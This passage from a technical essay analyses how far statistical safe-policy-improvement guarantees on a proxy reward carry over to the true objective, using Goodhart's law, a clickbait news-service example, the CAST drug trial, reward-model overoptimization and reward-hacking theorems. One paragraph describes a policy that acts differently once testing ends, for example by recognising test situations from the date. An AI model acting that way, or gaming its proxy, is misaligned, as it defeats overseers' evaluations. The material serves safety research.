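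The reassurance depends on the shape of the noise. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a goal with variance 1 and a proxy that is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. A proxy value of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, while a proxy value of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2, so the option with the lower score is better. Someone who knows the form of the noise can correct for it nearly perfectly, but a log of proxy values alone is not enough to tell which part of them is noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that heavy-tailed errors can also make optimization counterproductive.

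### Outside the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, people fit a simple rule to ordinary cases, and optimization then leads to cases where the rule is inaccurate. For example, a straight line can closely fit a short stretch of a curve but be far from the rest of it.

The certificate protects well when the rule predicts the proxy. Suppose the news service finds that headlines with no, one and two exclamation marks get click rates of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62. A straight line through these points predicts 0.92 for seven marks, which the baseline has never used. But readers find such headlines ridiculous, and the actual click rate would be 0.30. A policy that relied on the line would use seven marks everywhere. Importance sampling would estimate its return as zero, because the test data contain no visit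 with such a headline, and the service would keep the baseline. SPIBB would leave the probability of seven marks at zero, because their count in the data is zero. In problems with many steps, the robust method of Petrik and colleagues guards against the corresponding mistake about where an action leads.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the second kind a change in regime, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Bait in the news service has the same structure. Ordinary and good items make up 99.9% of what the baseline shows, and among them a higher click rate goes with a higher true reward. A straight line through these two types of item predicts a true reward of 0.83 for an item that everyone clicks, but the true reward of bait is −2.0.

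The certificates don't correct that prediction because they don't depend on it. The prediction is wrong about what a click is worth, and the log records only whether the click happened. SPIBB keeps bait rare while the log is short, but more data removes that protection, as the previous section showed. By then the service has an accurate estimate of bait's click rate, so SPIBB detects no extrapolation.

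Demski and Garrabrant warn that this failure may be invisible when optimization is weak. That is the case here, since the proxy's error about bait accounts for only 0.003 of the baseline's return. Even a reader survey could easily miss an effect that small. The same error accounts for 0.3 once the policy shows bait 10% of the time.

### What causes the proxy and what causes the goal

Randomness in the baseline makes it possible to establish cause and effect from a log, at least for the proxy. Suppose readers click 40% of the time by day and 60% in the evening, whatever the service shows them, and that half of all visits come in the evening. The baseline shows feature stories on 10% of daytime visits and 50% of evening visits. Features then have a raw click rate of 57% and other items 47%, even though features have no effect on clicks. The rates differ because features appear more often in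 the evening, when readers click more.

Importance sampling corrects for this. To estimate the return of a policy that always shows features, it gives a daytime feature a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and an evening feature a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The estimate is 0.50, the same as for a policy that always shows other items. The correction works because the service knows the probability of each choice in each situation, much as the organisers of a randomized trial know each participant's chance of receiving the drug. If an editor had picked the features by unrecorded judgement, the probabilities would be unknown and the correction impossible.

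A certificate can rule out one kind of causal Goodhart, in which an action is correlated with a high proxy value but doesn't cause it. It can't establish that an action which raises the proxy also improves the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways an action can raise the proxy without improving the goal. The proxy and the goal may share a cause that the action doesn't affect, or the action may set the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters test scores.

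The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-documented medical example. Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these extra beats, but before the trial nobody knew whether this lowered the risk. The trial recruited survivors with at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. As its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, each patient first tried one or more of three drugs while a portable heart monitor recorded the effect. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The trial then randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

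| Average follow-up of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The organisers stopped this part of the trial. By the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died (Journal Watch, 1991). The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account, attributes this to an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and little prospect of a long-term benefit.

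In the terms of safe policy improvement, the placebo is the baseline, suppression of extra beats is the proxy and survival is the true objective. The evidence on the proxy was about as strong as it could be, because a drug had already suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison. A guarantee that treatment suppressed extra beats better than placebo would have been correct, but treatment caused about 46 additional deaths per 1,000 patients in ten months.

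The result is also worse than a correlation that turned out not to be causal. If heart damage had caused both the extra beats and the deaths, and the drugs had affected only the beats, the two groups would have died at the same rate. The higher death rate among treated patients means that the drugs also harmed them in some way that the count of extra beats did not register. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that researchers attribute the deaths to scar tissue and a poor remaining blood supply in the patients' hearts. The review criticizes guidelines for then discouraging such drugs in other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. So even a direct measurement of the true outcome applies with confidence only to the kind of patient studied. A later section covers the conditions medical statisticians have worked out for this sort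 of proxy to be a valid surrogate for the real outcome.

### Reactions after deployment

People often respond to a measure once something depends on it. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the English health service, which set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been seen that quickly.

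Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who only anticipate how someone else will use a measure from agents whom the measure rewards. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In both cases the agents use the mechanisms already described, by exploiting noise, pushing the system to extremes or manipulating the proxy directly.

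A certificate accounts for gaming that is already in the log, but only as it affects the proxy. If some publishers already buy fake clicks, the recorded reward includes those clicks, and the certified proxy return will be right as long as the publishers carry on as before. The certificate doesn't cover publishers who change their behaviour because of the new policy.

Suppose the news service switches to showing only good items, and writers learn to disguise bait so that the software classifies it as good. Once a tenth of the items classified as good are bait, the proxy return has risen from 0.80 to 0.82 and the true return has fallen from 0.70 to 0.43, even though the policy has not changed. A new test would not reveal the problem, because the policy now beats the baseline's old click rate by more than before.

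The policy can also be the adversary. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of candidates is bound to include some that follow adversarial strategies, and that such a candidate would have no reason to reveal its strategy until testing is over. A test on logged data checks what a policy would have done in recorded situations. If the policy can distinguish these from live situations, perhaps by the date, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of its behaviour in use. SPIBB gives some protection because it copies the baseline in any state that the log does not contain. In large problems, software has to estimate which states resemble each other, and the protection depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

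### Overoptimization in language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how a true score changes as optimization raises a proxy score, and related the resulting curves to the four forms of Goodhart's law. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimized language models of the GPT-3 family against each proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

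The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The gold score, counted from the initial policy, closely followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

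They reasoned that regressional Goodhart alone could not produce this shape, because with normal noise or small bounded noise, the formula for shrinkage makes the gold score rise whenever the proxy score does. They linked regressional Goodhart to α, which sets how steeply the gold score rises at first compared with the proxy score. They attributed the later fall, governed by β, mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because they considered the language models of the time too weak for it, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models.

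This attribution is an interpretation, since the experiment did not vary the four forms separately. But the curves show where a comparison with a baseline would go wrong. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the initial policy's level at d = α/β. Beyond that point, if the formula still holds, the optimized policy is worse than the initial one. The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so the policy would pass a test on the proxy by a growing margin.

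In these experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. This is consistent with the earlier examples because the gold model labeled every comparison, so the data contained information about the true objective that a log of proxy rewards lacks. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting fresh labels in k rounds during training should raise the final gold score by β d log k. This would offset part of the extremal loss but none of the regressional loss. Their gold model was a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment could not measure how far the two differ.

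### When an error in the proxy does no harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify errors in a proxy reward as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on policy gradient training, which adjusts a policy in many small steps towards higher expected reward. They prove their results for one-step problems with a simple kind of policy and exact gradients.

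An error in an output's proxy reward is usually benign if that reward is below the initial policy's average, because training then moves probability away from the output anyway. It is also benign if the initial policy hardly ever produces the output, since each output influences training in proportion to its probability. An error can be beneficial if it gives a low reward to a mediocre output. When the best output is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward may settle on the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time, and undervaluing that output avoids the delay. Harmful errors include the familiar case of giving a bad output the highest proxy reward, as well as giving a bad output a middling proxy reward, which can delay training in the same way.

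These results imply that the danger of bait in the news service depends on how the service searches for a new policy. At the start of policy gradient training, the push towards an item is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.099 × 0.2698 for good items and 0.001 × 0.4698 for bait, which is 57 times smaller. Training would therefore move towards good items first, and readers would benefit if it stopped there. A method that computes the best policy directly, as SPIBB does among the actions it permits, chooses bait once the log is long enough, and its policy would pass the same test on clicks as the policy that benefits readers.

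The classification may lead to better ways of choosing a proxy, but it is not yet a reliable guide. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy, which counts how often a reward model prefers the right answer, with versions that ignore errors that are probably harmless. The adjusted versions were usually better at predicting which reward model would lead to the largest true improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

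The following table sets out the coverage for each form, on the assumption that the log meets the conditions of the theorem.

| Form | What the certificate covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Luck in the sample that made a policy look good | Lasting noise in the proxy, which inflates the gain with any amount of data |
| Extremal | Wrong predictions of the proxy return for rarely tried actions | Actions whose proxy reward is well known and whose true reward is far lower |
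| Causal | Whether the policy's actions raise the proxy, if the baseline's probabilities are known | Whether actions that raise the proxy also improve the goal |
| Adversarial | The effect on the proxy of gaming already in the log, if it continues unchanged | New gaming in response to the policy, and policies that act differently after the test |

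## Why more data about the proxy cannot certify the true objective

The main unknown the certificate leaves is how much the gap between proxy return and true return grows. Breaking the gap down by state and action shows what this growth depends on and why a log of proxy rewards can't bound it.

### One equation for the true gain

Write e(s, a) = R_proxy(s, a) − R_true(s, a) for the proxy's error on a state-action pair. A policy's gap is the average of this error, weighted by its occupancy measure, so the growth in the gap can be written pair by pair:

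true gain = proxy gain − Σ [μ_π(s, a) − μ_π₀(s, a)] × e(s, a)

where both gains are relative to the baseline. The sum is the change in expected proxy error between the two policies, which the certificate does not limit. For "always bait", the shares of ordinary, good and bait items change by −0.9, −0.099 and +0.999, and the errors are 0, 0.1 and 3.0. Bait alone therefore contributes 2.997 to the sum.

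The proxy's error on a pair matters only if the new policy changes how often that pair comes up. The proxy can be very wrong about bait without affecting the comparison, as long as the share of bait stays at 0.1%. An error that is the same on every pair doesn't matter either, because the changes in the occupancy measure add up to zero.

Enough logged data determines the proxy reward of every state-action pair the baseline visits, and how often a new policy would visit those pairs. But e also includes the true reward, which the log does not record.

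### The argument premise by premise

Could a cleverer method still get a guarantee about the true return out of the same log? It could not, given three premises:

1. The method chooses its policy using only the log, the baseline and δ.
2. The log holds states, actions and proxy rewards. The probability of any particular log depends on the environment, the baseline and the proxy reward, so it would be the same under a different true reward.
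3. The true reward may be any function of state and action.

Take any policy π whose occupancy measure differs from the baseline's, and let d(s, a) be the difference μ_π(s, a) − μ_π₀(s, a). Suppose the true reward is −d(s, a), so that a pair is bad to the extent that the new policy visits it more often than the baseline does. The true gain is then

Σ d(s, a) × (−d(s, a)) = −Σ d(s, a)²

which is negative, because d is not zero everywhere. This reward fits the log exactly as well as any other. So every policy that departs from the baseline's occupancy measure is worse than the baseline under some reward that the data cannot rule out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a difference in visit counts as a reward in the same way, to show that a harmful error in a model of the environment always has a counterpart in some harmful error in a reward.

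The reward −d is contrived, but ordinary-looking rewards can do the same. "Always good" has a true gain of 0.18 because a good item is worth 0.7. Suppose good items were worth only 0.3, perhaps because they have better headlines than ordinary items but less content. The same policy would then have a true loss of 0.18. Readers would click just as often, so the log would look the same.

A method can guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ that its policy is no worse than the baseline, whatever the true reward, only if it returns a different policy with probability at most 2δ. The returned policy varies with the log, and no single reward is bad for every policy the method might return, so the proof averages over rewards. Suppose the method changes the baseline policy with probability q, and draw the true reward of every pair at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, independently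 of the log. Each reward function is as likely as its negative, and a policy that beats the baseline under one loses to it under the other. Any changed policy is therefore worse than the baseline half the time, so the average failure rate is q/2. At least one reward must have a failure rate of q/2 or more, so a guarantee that covers every reward requires q ≤ 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the method has to keep the baseline at least 90% of the time, however long the log is.

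Allowing a margin ζ changes little, because no fixed margin is large enough for every reward. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies the loss by 1,000. If all rewards lie between −2 and 2, the worst possible loss is 2 × Σ |d(s, a)|. For "always good" this is 3.6, out of a maximum of 4 for any policy.

### Proxies that rank policies correctly

Some proxies do carry the certificate over exactly, because they rank all policies in the same order as the true reward:

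- Positive rescaling. If the proxy is c times the true reward, with c above zero, the proxy gain is c times the true gain.
- A constant offset. Adding the same number to every reward adds that number to every policy's return, and it cancels in the comparison.
- Potential-based shaping. Designers sometimes add a hint to the reward, such as a bonus for moving closer to a goal and a matching charge for moving away. They choose a number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the world moves from s to s′.

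Shaping is harmless because the added terms cancel along the way. Over a whole run they add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

which depends only on where the run starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount. In a one-step problem such as the news service, shaping is just a bonus that depends on the visitor and not on the item. If readers click more in the evening whatever the service shows them, clicks can still rank policies correctly.

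These relations and their combinations are the only ones that preserve the ranking of all policies. When one of them holds, a certificate with no margin also holds for the true return. A margin of ζ on the proxy return becomes ζ/c on the true return, so without knowing c, we can't tell how large a true loss the certificate allows.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. This condition is weaker than identical ranking, because one reward can give two policies equal returns when the other does not. The paper proves that over the set of all policies, two unhackable rewards must still rank every policy identically unless one of them gives all policies the same return. The result also holds when the set is limited to policies within some distance of the best proxy return,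 or to nearly deterministic policies.

This is because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. A policy for the news service is a set of three shares that add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. Each return rises steadily in one direction across this triangle. Unless the proxy and true returns rise in the same direction, moving in some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The baseline shows every kind of item some of the time, so it lies inside the triangle and a small step in that direction is always possible. For example, moving 1% of visits from ordinary items to bait raises the proxy return by 0.005 and lowers the true return by 0.025.

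For any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

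When the available policies lie on a line, two rewards that both vary along it either agree on every comparison or disagree on every comparison. The news service's policies lie on a line if the share of bait stays at 0.1% and only the split between ordinary and good items can change. Clicks and value then both rise with the share of good items. If good items were worth 0.3, value would fall as their share rose, and clicks would rank every pair of policies in the wrong order.

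Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts pairs of policies that no realistic search would find, and a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return does no damage if nobody finds it. Laidlaw and colleagues also call the requirement too restrictive. A certificate only requires the proxy to rank the new policy and the baseline correctly, and "always good" shows that a hackable proxy can do this. But the theorem means that similarity between the proxy and the true reward is not enough to guarantee it.

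### A longer log can make the result worse

SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for any action with too few examples in the log. Set the threshold at 100 visits and compare two logs from the news service:

| Length of log | Visits with bait | New policy | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 visits | about 10 | 99.9% good, 0.1% bait | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| 1,000,000 visits | about 1,000 | 100% bait | +0.47 | −2.52 |

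Only the longer log has enough examples of bait to pass the threshold, and SPIBB then shows nothing else.

Both policies' certificates are warranted. SPIBB's theorem guarantees almost nothing at this threshold, but a held-out test gives a stronger guarantee. On a fresh log of the same length, importance sampling with a t-test would give a 95% lower bound on the proxy gain of about 0.23 for the first policy and 0.42 for the second. The second policy would have the larger certified gain even though it is disastrous for readers.

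The switch comes when the log length multiplied by bait's share reaches the threshold. With a share of 0.1% and a threshold of 100, this happens at 100,000 visits. At that length, chance decides whether the log contains enough bait to reach the threshold. Logs this long are realistic, because Aftenposten's control group alone saw several times as many items. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would only postpone the switch to 10 million visits.

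The protection in the shorter log is incidental and fades as the data grow, sooner if the harmful item is more common. If the baseline showed bait on 10% of visits, a log of 1,000 visits would be enough to let the new policy show it more often. The same rule would also keep the policy from showing a rare item more often, even if it was excellent for readers. The service could raise the threshold in proportion to the log's size, so that anything below 1% of visits always keeps its baseline share. That would preserve the protection, but no longer for a statistical reason, because the service would be assuming that rare items are the ones on which clicks mislead.

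### Good policies from wrong rewards

In some experiments, learning from logs worked well even though the recorded reward was completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five learning algorithms. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true reward.

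Li and colleagues attribute this to two factors acting together. First, the algorithms are pessimistic. They assign low values to actions that could lead to situations missing from the log, so an agent learns to stay within the situations the log covers. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. Second, the logs had what they call a positive bias. Recording stopped when the robot fell, so long runs were good ones, and an agent that stayed within the data also stayed upright. The same effect appeared in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and every recorded run that touched lava ended early. A pessimistic algorithm found the key with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that imitated the log failed.

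The effect disappeared when the logs lacked this bias. For a running robot whose recorded runs all had the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that generated the data. They also did worse on logs that mixed many policies, because an agent can stay within such data in many ways, some of them bad. Li and colleagues conclude that wider coverage improves the best policy learnable from the true reward but can make learning more sensitive to a wrong one. The two logs from the news service show the same trade-off, where the count threshold determines what is covered.

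Later work shows how much the result depends on the data. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built logs for eight robot-arm tasks from the experience of agents that were still learning. Using one of the same algorithms as Li and colleagues, they trained on the true reward and on the same three wrong rewards. Success rates were 56% to 100% with the true reward, 0.2% to 26% with zeros, and at most 2.4% with negated rewards. Because they wanted logs on which the reward matters, these figures show that the robustness can disappear completely, but not how often it does. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses logs with this property for the same reason.

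*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that algorithms trained only on expert demonstrations make little use of the reward and mostly copy the expert. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports that reversing a growing share of the reward labels for an insulin-dosing policy significantly reduced performance only when every label was wrong. One explanation it offers is that the demonstrators were probably already aiming for good glucose control.

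These cases are consistent with the impossibility argument because the information about the true objective came from the people who decided which behaviour to record and when to stop. For example, someone ended the robot's runs when it fell because falling was bad. Positive bias is also defined using the true reward, since it measures how low the true return can be for a policy that stays within the data. Li and colleagues had to measure true returns to estimate this bias, which someone who has only the proxy cannot do.

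Pessimism therefore protects a designer who has independent reasons to trust the logged behaviour. If the news service's editors keep bait rare because they know it harms readers, its rarity is evidence about the true reward. But an algorithm that avoids only unfamiliar situations will not treat bait as unfamiliar after 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues warn that pessimism's bias can also conflict with what the user wants, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

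### A guarantee about a learned cost model

Guarantees for language models meet the same limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian framework to the training of chatbots. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses two sets of human judgements on pairs of answers, one about which answer is more helpful and one about which is more harmful. It trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Two stages follow:

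1. The method trains the chatbot to score highly on the reward model while keeping a deliberately inflated estimate of the average cost below a threshold.
2. It applies the usual Seldonian test to check that the average cost of the chatbot's answers to held-out prompts is below the threshold.

Under the theorem, the probability that the method returns a chatbot whose expected cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the average cost is normally distributed and that the prompts after deployment resemble those in the test. This cost is the output of the learned cost model. If that model gives a low cost to some kind of harmful answer, such answers count as safe in training, in the test and in the theorem. More held-out prompts would make the estimate of the average cost more precise but would not correct that error.

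The threshold raises a further problem because nothing in HC-RLHF's training objective determines what a cost of zero means. The cost model learns from comparisons, and it assumes that the probability that people judge one answer more harmful than another depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to every cost would therefore fit the judgements equally well, yet it could make a chatbot that had passed the test fail it. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, used extra training terms that pushed costs up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. The offset would cancel if the test compared the new chatbot's average cost with the old one's on the same prompts instead of with a fixed number.

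Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times with δ = 0.1, each time on 1,000 resampled training examples, and found no failures on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which just supports the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe one. A failure was also defined as an average cost above the threshold according to the same cost model that the safety test uses, so the experiment checks the statistics but cannot detect errors in the cost model. The same is true of a second experiment with five thresholds, in which HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, with one run of each method.

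GPT-4's comparisons are separate evidence because GPT-4 is not the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues drew 100 new prompts and had GPT-4 compare the answers of chatbots based on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model. The starting model here is the chatbot before training on the reward and cost models.

| HC-RLHF compared with | Judged on | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Helpfulness | 87% | 2% | 11% |
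| Starting model | Harmlessness | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Safe RLHF | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The theorem covers none of the GPT-4 comparisons. The one with the starting model is the closest the study comes to testing against a baseline on something other than the certified quantity. Its result is strongly positive and suggests that the cost model captured a good part of what GPT-4 rates as harmful. The advantage over Safe RLHF in harmlessness is less certain, since equally harmless chatbots would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for human judgement, and 100 prompts are too few to reveal rare but serious harms.

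### Whether "any function" is too pessimistic

The obvious objection to the impossibility argument is that its third premise allows the true reward to be any function at all, which nobody believes. Designers choose clicks as a proxy because people tend to click on things they value, and a reward such as −d, built to defeat one particular policy, is not plausible.

That criticism of the premise is fair, but the problem does not require an extreme reward. "Always bait" is worse than the baseline whenever bait is worth less than about 0.52 to the reader, a proxy error of only about 0.48. If bait is shown once in a thousand visits, an error of that size changes the baseline's true return by about 0.0005, so the designers could easily have missed it when they chose clicks as the proxy.

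Assigning a probability to each possible reward, instead of allowing "any function", doesn't make click data more informative about the true reward. Suppose the editors think there is a 90% chance that bait is worth as much as its click rate suggests and a 10% chance that it is worth −2.0. After a billion visits they know the click rate almost perfectly, but the chance that bait is worth −2.0 is still 10%, because the clicks would have been the same either way. They can't give a 95% guarantee on the true return of "always bait" until they learn something about its value from another source.

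The objection does show that a guarantee could come from a defensible limit on how wrong the proxy can be. The simplest limit is a cap c on the size of every pair's error. The sum in the error equation is then at most c × Σ |d(s, a)|, so "always good" is certain to improve on the baseline if c is below about 0.15. The errors on ordinary and good items are within that cap, but the error on bait is 3.0. Laidlaw and colleagues reject caps of this kind because, in many realistic cases, the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

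## Guarantees from a correlation between proxy and true reward

A proxy that is badly wrong about a few rare items can't meet a tight cap on every error. But designers usually choose a proxy because it works on ordinary behaviour, so a limit on its errors there is easier to defend. Laidlaw and colleagues use this idea to derive a lower bound on the gain in true return, assuming that proxy and true reward are correlated over the states and actions that the baseline visits.

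### From a cap to an average

The cap is easiest to compare with other limits in terms of total variation distance, the share of visits that a new policy moves from some state-action pairs to others. It equals half the sum of |d(s, a)|, where d(s, a) is again the change in how often a pair comes up. The gap between proxy and true return grows most if every moved visit goes from the pair with the lowest error to the pair with the highest, so

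growth in the gap ≤ (highest error − lowest error) × total variation distance

"Always good" moves 90.1% of visits, and the errors in the news service range from 0 to 3.0. The limit on the gap's growth is therefore 2.70, but the gap grows by only 0.087. The limit is loose because it includes the full error for bait, which this policy never shows.

A better limit weights each error by how often the baseline encounters it. Let σ_e be the standard deviation of the proxy's error over the baseline's visits, and measure the change of policy by the chi-squared divergence:

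χ² = Σ d(s, a)² / μ_π₀(s, a)

Because of the division, moving visits to a rare pair costs far more than moving them to a common one. The growth in the gap is the sum of d(s, a) × e(s, a). Subtract the baseline's average error from every e(s, a), which leaves the sum unchanged. Now multiply each error by the square root of μ_π₀(s, a) and divide each d(s, a) by it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares, which gives

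growth in the gap ≤ σ_e × √χ²

For "always good", σ_e is 0.099 and √χ² is 3.02, so the limit is 0.299. This is a ninth of the previous limit but still slightly exceeds the policy's proxy gain of 0.270, so a small true loss remains possible. For "always bait", √χ² is 31.6 and the limit is 3.13, close to the actual growth of 2.99.

### The correlated proxy and its theorem

Some of the error in σ_e is harmless, because positive rescaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A correlation ignores such differences in scale.

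The correlation r is the average of P × T over the baseline's visits, where P is the proxy reward minus its average over those visits, divided by its standard deviation over them, and T is the true reward standardized in the same way. The proxy is r-correlated if r is above zero. In the news service, the standard deviations are σ_proxy = 0.091 and σ_true = 0.100, and r is 0.46. Bait accounts for only one visit in a thousand, but without it r would be 1, because only two kinds of item would remain and both rewards are higher for the good ones.

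The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on state-action pairs that the baseline rarely visits. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized for speed in the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Highway traffic flowed freely, but the cars behind the automated ones never got onto the highway.

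Write G for a policy's proxy gain divided by σ_proxy. The theorem, which I will call the correlation bound, is

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ G − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

We can prove the theorem by writing the proxy as P = rT + U, where rT is the part along the true reward and U is the remainder. Over the baseline's visits, U averages zero and is uncorrelated with T. The variances of rT and U therefore add up to P's variance of 1, so U has variance 1 − r². Over the new policy's visits, P averages G, T averages the true gain divided by σ_true, and U averages at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² by the chi-squared limit above. Substituting these into P = rT + U and rearranging gives the theorem.

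For "always good", G is 2.97 and the deduction is 0.887 × 3.02 = 2.68. Dividing the remainder of 0.29 by r and multiplying by σ_true gives a guaranteed true gain of at least 0.063. The actual gain is 0.183. For "always bait", G is 5.17 but the deduction is 28.0, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 4.94.

Once r is known, more data about the proxy becomes useful again. G in the theorem is the actual proxy gain, and the theorem covers "always good" only if that gain exceeds 0.243. A held-out log of 10,000 visits typically gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.23, which is too low. With about 26,000 visits, the lower bound typically reaches 0.243, and the bound and the theorem together then guarantee an improvement for readers, but no amount of data would give that guarantee for "always bait".

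### The worst reward with the same correlation

Liu and colleagues approach the problem as a contest. For a given policy, an adversary picks the worst true reward among all those with correlation r, and the designer picks the policy whose worst case is best. The adversary's reward is low on pairs that the new policy visits much more often than the baseline does, as far as the correlation with the proxy permits. Solving for it gives the max-min bound:

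true gain / σ_true ≥ r G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

This follows from splitting the true reward, rather than the proxy, as T = rP + W, with W uncorrelated with P. The term rP contributes rG. Because W is uncorrelated with P, only the part of the policy change that is also uncorrelated with P can affect W's average. Removing the other part reduces χ² to χ² − G².

Both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition. The max-min bound is positive when r²G² exceeds (1 − r²)(χ² − G²), and moving the G² terms to one side turns this into

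G > √(1 − r²) × √χ²

which is the condition for the correlation bound. The max-min bound therefore approves no additional policies, but it guarantees a larger gain for those that pass. For "always good" it gives 0.090 instead of 0.063. When r is small, the most that the correlation bound can guarantee at a given χ² is about half of what the max-min bound can.

With only three kinds of item, the adversary has very little choice. Once the baseline's true return, σ_true and r are fixed, exactly two rewards fit:

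| | Ordinary | Good | Bait | True gain of "always good" | True gain of "always bait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the example | 0.500 | 0.700 | −2.00 | 0.183 | −2.52 |
| The only alternative | 0.504 | 0.607 | 3.51 | 0.090 | 2.99 |

A correlation of 0.46 is therefore as consistent with bait being excellent as with it being terrible. The policy with the best worst case shows good items on 98.3% of visits and bait on 1.7%. It gains 0.138 over the baseline under either reward, but shows bait about 17 times as often as the baseline does. A designer who knew which reward was right would do better with "always good".

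### How much optimization a correlation supports

Suppose now that the service has a great many items and that their proxy rewards follow a normal distribution over the baseline's visits. A common way to optimize is exponential reweighting, which multiplies each item's probability by e^(tP) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This raises the average proxy reward by t standard deviations, so G = t, and χ² comes to e^(t²) − 1. The condition for a guarantee becomes

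t² > (1 − r²) × (e^(t²) − 1)

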